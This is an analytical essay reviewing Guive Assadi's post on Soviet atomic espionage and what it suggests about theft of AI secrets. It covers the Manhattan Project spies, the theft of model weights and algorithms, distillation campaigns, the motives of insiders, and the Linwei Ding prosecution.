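# Guive Assadi's "Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance"

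## The post and the Soviet theft of the bomb design

Guive Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) is an essay on what Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project might teach people concerned with the development of advanced AI. Espionage here means obtaining another project's secret information without its consent, for a rival state or company. Assadi published the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in the dangers of AI. It is a short version of a report that has additional sections, a bibliography and an appendix listing the spies in the bomb project. Matthew Gentzel supervised the work, and a fellowship from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative supported it.

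Both copies are signed only with the handle GAA, and GAA's LessWrong profile lists no real name. According to the notes for Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi has a master's degree in history from Cambridge and has worked as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Assadi concludes that spying on AI projects would probably raise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Spies help the second project in a race catch up with the first, and a leader with close rivals can spend less effort on safety. Spying also makes rivals more hostile to each other. He thinks the amount there is to steal depends on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that existing techniques can produce transformative AI if given enough computing power and data. Transformative AI would change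 the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If the hypothesis is true, fewer decisive ideas remain for a spy to steal, though engineering detail and some practical know-how could still leak. Future spies might act from nationalism, for money, or because they believe software should be open to all. Assadi also sees drawbacks in the obvious defences. Secrecy may leave AI systems harder to understand, and background checks may drive good scientists from conscientious projects to careless ones.

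### What the Americans published and what the spies took

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves directed it. Most of the work went into producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

On August 11, 1945, five days after the first bomb fell on Japan, the US government released an official account of the project, the Smyth Report. It revealed the project's scale, the resources it had used and which methods looked promising. Readers could also infer that a method missing from the report had probably failed. People have been puzzled ever since that Groves, who was known for strict security, allowed its release. Drawing on the historian Alex Wellerstein, Assadi attributes the decision to both principle and damage control.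 Some officials believed that the public in a democracy should know about such an important matter, and many expected the Soviets to find out most of the contents anyway. A single authorised account also made clear what people could and could not discuss, at a time when investigative journalists and tens of thousands of former employees were beginning to talk. Groves feared that uncontrolled leaks would lead to a fight in Congress.

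The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), traces the quarrel over the release of the Smyth Report to a disagreement about which secrets were most useful. Groves wanted to guard the most advanced technical details. His critics thought that a rival would save more time by knowing the general outlines of the American programme, and Gordin judges that in the late 1940s they were "more right than wrong". The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers whom they drafted into the effort. Stalin had decided to follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. Neither Groves nor his critics knew how much Soviet intelligence had already collected, and the Soviets used that material to fill in some of what the report left out.

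The spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, enough to convey far more than basic ideas. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, one of the project's main production sites. Alan Nunn May supplied data on the Chalk River reactor in Canada and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, the two most important spies in the project, reported on ways to separate the uranium a bomb needs from the far more common kind it cannot use. The spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, though Assadi adds that senior people were over-represented among them.

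Two spies separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets copied it for their first weapon. Because the two sources agreed, Soviet scientists could be more confident that the design would work and that the FBI had not planted it. That confidence mattered because the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to believe they would be killed if the first test failed.

The stolen design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the Western Allies had worked hard to corner. With the poorer ore left to them, the Soviets would have found it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium for the simpler type of bomb, but they could still use that ore to make plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design, and the spies had provided one. Assadi infers that the West undermined its own attempt to control the raw material by failing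 to keep the design secret. The inference is sound, but the theft weakened the ore strategy only for as long as Soviet physicists would have needed to work out a plutonium design themselves.

### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) Assadi considers the most thorough study of the Soviet programme in English, reports that the best estimates have the Soviets building a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved them two to three years. According to Holloway, the Soviets could make good use of what the spies sent because they had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and, by 1941, had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. He also thinks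 that espionage would have mattered more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to it during the war.

Gordin is more doubtful, and considers it an open question whether the Soviets saved any time at all, since they laboriously checked, rechecked and adapted the material. He grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Assadi answers that checking data and designs already in hand should be easier than deriving new ones, so it is natural to assume the Soviets saved some time until somebody shows otherwise. He gives only a little deference to Holloway's figure of two to three years, which looks to him like a subjective guess with no quantitative model of bomb timelines behind it.

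Assadi's answer is hard to dispute as a point about design work, but it settles less about the date of the test. The parts of a bomb programme run side by side, and the slowest one fixes the finishing date. Whatever their designers knew, the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. If those steps would have taken until 1949 anyway, a ready-made design brought the test forward very little. But the Soviets also learned from intelligence which route to pursue before they committed scarce ore and labour to it, and a wrong choice at that stage could have delayed them by years. Spying could plausibly have brought the test forward by six months or by two years, and nothing that Assadi, Holloway or Gordin offers would rule out either figure.

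### Stalin's decision on Korea

Assadi proposes that the two-year gain mattered historically because a later Soviet bomb would have affected the Korean War, which began on June 25, 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. In his account, Stalin refused to support such an invasion in 1948 because he feared American intervention, and agreed to it in 1950 partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. Stalin did not think the bomb very significant strategically, but he understood how much importance the Americans attached to it. For the link between the bomb and Stalin's decision, Assadi relies on John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, who write about Soviet espionage and are not specialists on Korea.

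Specialists give the link some support. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian who has worked extensively in Soviet archives, cites a Soviet summary of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in Moscow in spring 1950. Stalin told Kim that the international situation had changed enough to permit action. He talked mainly about the communist victory in China and the new Soviet alliance with Beijing, but added that the Soviet bomb had made the Americans even more reluctant to interfere.

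The timing suggests that the bomb played a smaller role in Stalin's decision. In late September 1949, almost a month after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership again rejected a North Korean proposal to attack the South. Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950. By then Mao had proclaimed the People's Republic, American combat troops had left South Korea, and the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, had publicly described a defensive line in Asia that did not include South Korea. Stalin already had the bomb when he refused, so the bomb alone cannot explain why he later agreed. It was one consideration among several and probably not the most important.

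Assadi goes further and argues that without the spies there would have been a "substantially greater chance" of a delayed war in Korea, or of none. Even if Gordin is right that the spies reduced uncertainty but saved no time, they would still have removed the chance that an unaided Soviet programme ran into bad luck and finished late. Assadi's outcome requires both that the unaided programme runs late and that Stalin, lacking a bomb in early 1950, refuses Kim. If the first has probability *p*, and the second has probability *q* given the first, then the probability that the spies made the difference is *p* × *q*. This is one in four if both values are one in two, and one in twenty-five if both are one in five. Nobody knows the true values, but the refusal of September 1949 and the weight Stalin gave to China both suggest that *q* is not high, because much of what moved him had nothing to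 do with the bomb. "Substantially" is therefore too strong, but the evidence does support the milder wording of Assadi's abstract, that the gain in speed "may" have been strategically significant.

Assadi also points out that a government confident of soon having a powerful weapon may behave more aggressively before the weapon exists. That is plausible in general, but it cannot explain the Korean War, because Stalin consented to it after the Soviet bomb test.

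### Whether the bomb is a good guide to AI

Assadi applies these lessons to AI for two reasons. The early nuclear period resembles the strategic situations that some researchers expect advanced AI to create, and governments may increase the resemblance by imitating the Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 other works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about governing AI. Assadi's essay is not in its reference list, perhaps because Hatz searched for journal articles, preprints and policy reports, not forum posts.

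One of the works she reviews, by the philosopher Toby Ord, draws a different lesson from the same spies. Ord argues that even with security at the level of Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful systems, because they will have very little time left by then. This advice assumes that espionage will succeed, so anyone who doubts that companies can keep their secrets has more reason to follow it than Assadi's suggestion that people who care about safety consider working against espionage, though the two are compatible.

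The critics whom Hatz cites object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to be useful. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has applications across the whole economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, and its course is fast and hard to predict. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has settled the question as Hiroshima did for the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) published the conclusions of a roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons, whose participants likewise stressed that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology while private firms drive AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from rules suited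 to particular sectors.

Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. The differences are a strong reason not to copy nuclear institutions, for example by creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. But researchers also use the comparison to borrow concepts from the theory of deterrence and arms control, to learn from policies that failed, and to get a hearing for ambitious proposals by pointing out that great powers once discussed equally ambitious ones. These uses don't require a close resemblance, and sometimes a difference is what makes the comparison worthwhile, as when a researcher finds out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

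This defence fits some parts of Assadi's essay better than others. He often uses the Soviet case to find questions worth asking about AI, such as which kinds of information a thief could use and what sort of person becomes a spy, and a loose resemblance is enough for that. He needs a closer resemblance when he argues from the years the Soviets may have gained that even a small gain in speed matters strategically for any truly transformative technology. There he is generalising from a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened without the spies. Hatz notes that Ord and the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe warn about this weakness in their own work on the bomb.

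Of the differences the critics list, AI's commercial character bears most directly on espionage. When a reader raised it, Assadi agreed that it was very important and admitted that he had covered it only in passing, apart from its effect on spies' motives. In a related case from nuclear history, A. Q. Khan, who became a central figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, gathered his knowledge while working at a civilian nuclear plant in the Netherlands. Security there was light because the Dutch had no bomb of their own to protect.

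## What could be stolen from an AI project

Assadi sorts a project's secrets by how easily one person can pass them to another, and simple, abstract ideas are the easiest. The idea behind the plutonium bomb that the Soviets copied fits in a sentence: explosives packed around a plutonium core squeeze it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. The AI equivalent would be a new learning algorithm that is essential to building the system and that a researcher could write down in a few pages.

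Detailed engineering involves more information to steal. In the bomb project, much of it concerned the plants that separated uranium, and Soviet spies showed that such material can be stolen in large quantities. In AI, it would include how a company prepares its data, keeps a long training run stable and links many thousands of chips together. Assadi quotes Gwern Branwen, a writer who champions the scaling hypothesis, on copying such an effort: "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". Assadi thinks chip manufacture could also become a target if governments took up AI research and restricted the trade in chips. The United States has since restricted that trade.

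Tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and cannot easily write down, is the hardest to steal. Assadi's main example is research taste, a sense of which problems are worth working on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes doctoral students acquiring it by watching how their advisers react to proposals. Assadi leaves open whether the best researchers at the leading project have much better taste than those at the runner-up. If they do, a rival needs the researchers themselves. The Soviet Union brought home two of its atomic spies, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, but distrust limited its use of them. A company can get such people more easily, by legally hiring them from a competitor, so tacit knowledge probably moves more freely between AI companies than it did between wartime weapons programmes.

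### Whether scaling leaves little to steal

Assadi's central claim about AI follows from this sorting. If the scaling hypothesis is true, the leader has no decisive idea that the runner-up lacks. The runner-up is short of money and hardware, and spies can't steal a data centre. So there is probably no algorithm that would help a rival as much as the plutonium design helped the Soviets, and spying matters less than it would if progress depended on a breakthrough. Assadi makes exceptions for engineering and tacit knowledge, and for ideas about data or about assembling computing power.

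The weak step in this argument is the inference that, without a decisive idea, an AI project has less worth stealing. The scaling hypothesis is about what is eventually sufficient, but what matters in a race is who gets there first. Suppose a project's effective computing power is *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power of its chips and *A* is the efficiency of its methods. The hypothesis implies that a project can reach any required level by raising *C* far enough, even if *A* never improves. But if the leader's unpublished methods make its *A* ten times as high, the runner-up needs ten times as much computing power to keep up, and a spy who delivers those methods saves it that expense. By Holloway's estimate, the Soviets were in a similar position, since they could have built a bomb unaided but the stolen design was still worth having.

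### Copying the finished model

The short version of Assadi's essay does not discuss the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model. For weights, the scaling hypothesis points to the opposite of Assadi's conclusion. If ability comes mainly from costly training, a thief who copies the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it. The atomic spies had nothing comparable to offer, because even with a complete bomb design, the Soviets had to produce their own plutonium.

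The Chinese company DeepSeek quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model. If breaking into a company and copying a model cost $2 million, stealing a model that cost $5.6 million to train would save the thief $3.6 million. If the model cost a hundred times as much to train, the same break-in would save $558 million. Larger training runs make theft more valuable without making the file much harder to copy. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the training data. A thief would get the benefit of that data as well, so the savings would be even larger.

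Stolen weights are of limited use to a thief, who needs many advanced chips to run a large model for more than a few users. The weights also don't show how the developer chose the data or steered the training, so the thief can use and adapt the model but learns little about building its successor. The stolen copy therefore loses value as the owner releases better models.

That second limit is weakening. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI. It defines this threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version of an outside investigation that Anthropic has already crossed it. Someone who steals a model that can do AI research can use it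 to help build the next one, but how much it helps is limited by the chips they have to run it.

### What unpublished methods are worth

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, emphasized the difference between weights and algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. He thought the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would be of little use to China, and that stealing weights would become dangerous later, when a model could automate AI research. He argued that the methods needed protection immediately because companies were already developing the techniques such a model would depend on. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, two years of secret improvements are equivalent to having roughly ten times as much computing power, and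 four years to having roughly a hundred times as much.

Aschenbrenner also expected companies to run short of text for simple scaling and to need new methods, such as reinforcement learning, to go further. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Later results support his view that it would be important. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of such reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed no change. Companies also began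 to spend more computing power on each answer at about that time, so the speed-up cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

This kind of advantage can last. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI coding agents. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was not held back by lack of the basic idea, because DeepSeek had publicly described its own reasoning method in January 2025. A spy could have shortened the delay only by stealing the engineering details.

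The newest evidence concerns pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and acknowledged that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Rivals can learn from these curves that pretraining still improves models, much as readers of the Smyth Report learned which routes to a bomb looked promising.

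In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. They take the form *L* = *L*₀ + *kC*^(−*a*), where *L* is the loss, *L*₀ is the lowest loss attainable, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *k* and *a* are positive constants. If *C* grows by the same factor every year, the gap between *L* and *L*₀ shrinks by a constant proportion, so each yearly fall is smaller than the last. A sudden steepening has to come from better methods or data, an unusual jump in computing power, or a fault in the measurement.

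The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. Under this explanation, there was no sudden leap in discovery, but a spy at OpenAI shortly before the change could have stolen up to two years of improvements that had not appeared in any product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits to having tested on a small amount of text. The public figures do not show how much of the fall came from methods, which a spy can copy, and how much from chips.

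Assadi's exception for ideas about data looks well chosen. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that newer designs have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. Because they used only public material, they could not measure what companies keep secret, but a secret rule for filtering text would fit in a short document.

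### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without spying or breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms is disputed.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic later told US senators that a laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic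 had described five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) attributes 151 million of these to Alibaba.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copying helped. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and write that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

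Chen and Zhang (2026), in the Chinese Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate in itself, so pointing out that it is widely used does not answer the complaint about fake accounts.

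Distillation is an awkward example of espionage, because any paying customer can see a model's ordinary answers, and it reveals neither the weights nor the methods behind them. But it shows where the nuclear comparison falls short. AI companies sell access to their models, which the United States did not do with its bombs. An AI company therefore loses some of its lead through its product, however well it protects its files and staff.

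### Uranium and chips

Assadi extends his point about the uranium ore and the stolen design to AI, where controls on information and materials might also support each other. For AI, the materials are chips and the machines that make them.

Whether the two controls strengthen each other or work independently depends on the methods. Suppose that the leader has ten times the runner-up's computing power and methods ten times as efficient, for a hundredfold advantage overall. Each control then protects a tenfold advantage, whether or not the other fails. But Davidson (2026) observes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A thief who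 is short of chips gains less from such methods, so a chip control also reduces the value of spying, as Assadi supposed.

A shortage of chips also gives a rival more reason to steal, just as low-quality uranium ore made the plutonium design more valuable to the Soviets. Distillation is especially attractive to such a rival because the victim's chips produce the answers used for training.

Unlike ore, chips are useful to people who don't possess them. A laboratory can rent computing power in a data centre abroad, so a control that only stops chips from crossing a border leaves a gap. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, leaves a second gap because the other model can run on someone else's chips. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies get round American companies' regional restrictions on their models through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

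## Why insiders spy and why security misses them

A rival can copy a model's answers from outside, but it usually needs an insider to get engineering details and unpublished methods. An insider is a person with authorised access to a project who could leak its secrets. Assadi studies Fuchs and Hall closely to learn why insiders become spies.

### Two physicists and their reasons

Klaus Fuchs had been a Communist Party activist in Germany and fled to England after the Nazis took power. He joined British nuclear weapons research there and told a German communist leader that he had information Moscow might want. He kept spying when the British sent him to America to work on the bomb, where his sister helped him contact his courier. He later accepted money from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. He told the courier that he took it to prove his loyalty, because he had heard the Soviets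 used payment to bind their agents morally.

In 1949, British and American intelligence identified Fuchs by decrypting Soviet cables and matching the cover names "Charles" and "Rest" to his known movements. A British investigator, James Skardon, hid the source of this information and let Fuchs believe he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

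Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. Hall was a communist too, but the main reason he gave was the balance of power. Since nobody could take the bomb away from other countries, he said, the Soviet Union had to keep up with its development or face blackmail at a future peace conference. The decrypted cables exposed him as well. He did not confess, and the US government could not use the cables in court without revealing that it could read them, so it did not prosecute him.

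Both men gave unreliable accounts of their motives. Fuchs wrote in his confession that his conscience had turned him against the Soviets, but after his release he told KGB officers in Moscow that bourgeois ideology had misled him for a time. Hall said in the 1990s that he had originally meant only to alert the Soviets to the bomb project, although in 1944 he had wanted them to follow its "experiments and construction". Both offered their help at great risk and without asking for money, which is better evidence that they acted from conviction.

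Assadi thinks most of the atomic spies were motivated by ideology because spying was so risky. When a spy can expect decades in prison or death, only someone irrational or desperate for money would do it for personal gain, and such people make poor spies. Assadi also mentions another explanation, which is that Soviet communism had followers among educated people worldwide in the 1930s and 1940s, so Moscow rarely needed to pay physicists for secrets. Later history favours this second explanation. By the 1980s communism had lost most of its appeal, American penalties were still severe, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for more than $2 million. Ames was in debt, as Assadi would predict, but he was a highly effective spy.

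Assadi also observes that the atomic spies found it easier to start spying than to stop. Fuchs, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer had help from relatives, whom they might have let down or endangered by quitting. A spy who had taken money could not pretend that his contacts were innocent and could expect a harsher sentence, which made confessing less attractive. Some spies broke these ties anyway. Fuchs confessed although he had taken money, and Greenglass gave evidence that sent his sister and brother-in-law to the electric chair.

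### How the Manhattan Project missed them

Assadi, drawing on Wellerstein, writes that the project's security effort achieved most of its aims. It kept out Axis spies, kept most scientists from seeing the whole project, and kept Congress and the public from learning that the project existed, but it failed to keep out Soviet spies. Groves was particularly worried that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut it off, or investigate the project's leaders after the war. At later hearings on atomic spying, he argued that his security staff had focused more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty.

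The Manhattan Project's staff thought they had dealt with spying. The Manhattan District History, the project's internal record, stated in 1944 that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* describes the long-withheld page containing this claim. The same page praises agents for their disguises: one worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and others posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers. Such methods are useful for watching a suspect, but nobody suspected Hall, who volunteered to the Soviets in 1944.

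Assadi gives two further reasons for the failure. First, the FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and were hostile to each other. Second, many of the world's best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, so the project could not be strict about politics if it wanted their talent. Groves ordered that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, be cleared despite the objections of security officers who distrusted his communist associations.

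The shortage of talent probably mattered more than the quarrel between the agencies. Better relations between the FBI and the army would not have stopped Fuchs, because the British had cleared him despite knowing of reports that he was a communist, and the Americans accepted that clearance. Codebreakers, rather than anyone watching the staff, identified Fuchs and Hall from Soviet messages, and only after both had handed over what they knew.

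### Who might spy on an AI project

Assadi expects nationalism to motivate some AI spies because it is still widespread, unlike loyalty to international communism. It can motivate people in private business too, because an engineer may consider it patriotic to help a company in their home country. Others might act from a belief in open software, which is common among programmers and rare elsewhere. He also expects money to matter more than it did in the bomb project. People generally join companies to earn money, companies have nothing like the government's security clearances, and he thinks the penalties for stealing from them are lower.

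Assadi wrote on the EA Forum, in reply to the reader who had asked about AI's commercial uses, that a corporate spy can expect to lose a job or face a lawsuit, whereas an atomic spy faced prison or execution. In the same reply he gave the example of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who acted out of nationalism. Assadi describes Khan's workplace as a civilian nuclear power plant, but Khan worked for FDO, an engineering firm that served Urenco, a European company whose centrifuges enrich uranium for reactor fuel. This correction makes the example more relevant to AI. A power plant would have taught Khan little about making a bomb, but the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, so a commercial supplier was protecting technology for one of the most sensitive steps in bomb-making.

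Another reader pointed out that governments can break the law more freely than companies when recruiting spies, for example by using blackmail, threats to relatives or seduction. The reader added that this limits only who arranges the spying, because a government can use these methods on a company's staff. Assadi's essay also warns that states may force unwilling citizens or firms to help them. The risk of coercion is especially hard to detect through vetting, because someone with no debts or foreign loyalties may still have parents abroad who could be threatened.

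### The case of Linwei Ding

A recent American prosecution tests several of these predictions. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, he looked for a job in China through a recruiter, who put him in touch with six companies, with little success. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and began uploading Google's documents to a personal account. Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and presented it to investors in Beijing in November 2023 while still working for Google.

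Ding uploaded over 14,000 pages, more than all the atomic spies took combined. But page counts are a poor measure of value, and prosecutors identified trade secrets on only 2,425 of his pages. They offered no evidence that he passed the files to anyone or even opened them after the upload, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

Assadi's claim about penalties does not match the written law. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that each count of stealing trade secrets under the US Economic Espionage Act carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state, carries up to 15 years and $5 million. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each.

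In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria noted at a hearing that Ding had uploaded the files by April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. An insider who steals first and looks for a government partner later may therefore escape the heavier espionage charge for the theft itself. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

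On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports it as $2,500. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

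Assadi was thus wrong to suggest that a corporate spy risks only dismissal or a lawsuit, but closer to the truth about how severely courts punish spies. Ding's sentence was about a fifteenth of the maximum for a single espionage count. Another man was sentenced to time served after pleading guilty in a US court to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. Two sentences are a small sample, and an immigrant such as Ding can also lose the right to live in the United States. Still, someone who expects to earn a fortune from a start-up may well find a year in prison a tolerable risk.

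Ding seems to have acted mainly for money and advancement. He told a Chinese government talent programme that he wanted to help China build "world class" computing infrastructure, but applicants to these programmes have an incentive to sound patriotic.

### How Google missed him

Google's monitoring system recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If a detection rule wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them, investigators would face 60 false alarms a day. Ding also made himself harder to detect by pasting text from internal documents into a notes application and turning the notes into PDF files. This stripped out the authors' names and folder details that the software used to spot confidential material. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office. Ding's laptop's internet address showed he was in China, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

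In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator interviewed him by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and closed the case. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but The Wire China reports that the company understood its extent only after an outsider told it about his presentation in Beijing. When the FBI searched his house, he was due to fly to China the next day.

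Google, like the Manhattan Project, discovered the theft of its secrets through evidence from where they ended up. Ding advertised to investors what he had learned at Google, so somebody eventually noticed. If a government had recruited him, it would have kept quiet, and Google might never have found out.

### Other cases and their motives

The same bias affects every list of known cases, because careless thieves are easier to catch. Still, other recent cases also point to careers and family ties as motives. Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI too, but a judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that OpenAI's engineers knew of any disclosure, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses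 Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that the judge saw questions about an applicant's past projects as a routine part of hiring, which leaves hiring as a legal way to gain a rival's tacit knowledge.

In February 2026, US prosecutors charged two sisters who had worked at Google, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that all three are Iranian nationals and that the secrets concern a processor for Google's phones. The US Department of Justice alleges that Samaneh's device opened about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen while she was in Iran. If prosecutors prove the charges, the defendants will have relied on relatives, as the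 atomic spies did, though a family tie does not explain why any of them began. The case would also show how easily an insider can evade file-monitoring software by photographing a screen, which leaves no record of an upload.

None of the insiders in these cases appears to have acted from a belief in open source. This may be because people who hold that belief can act on it legally by working for a company that publishes its models.

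### What AI companies guard against

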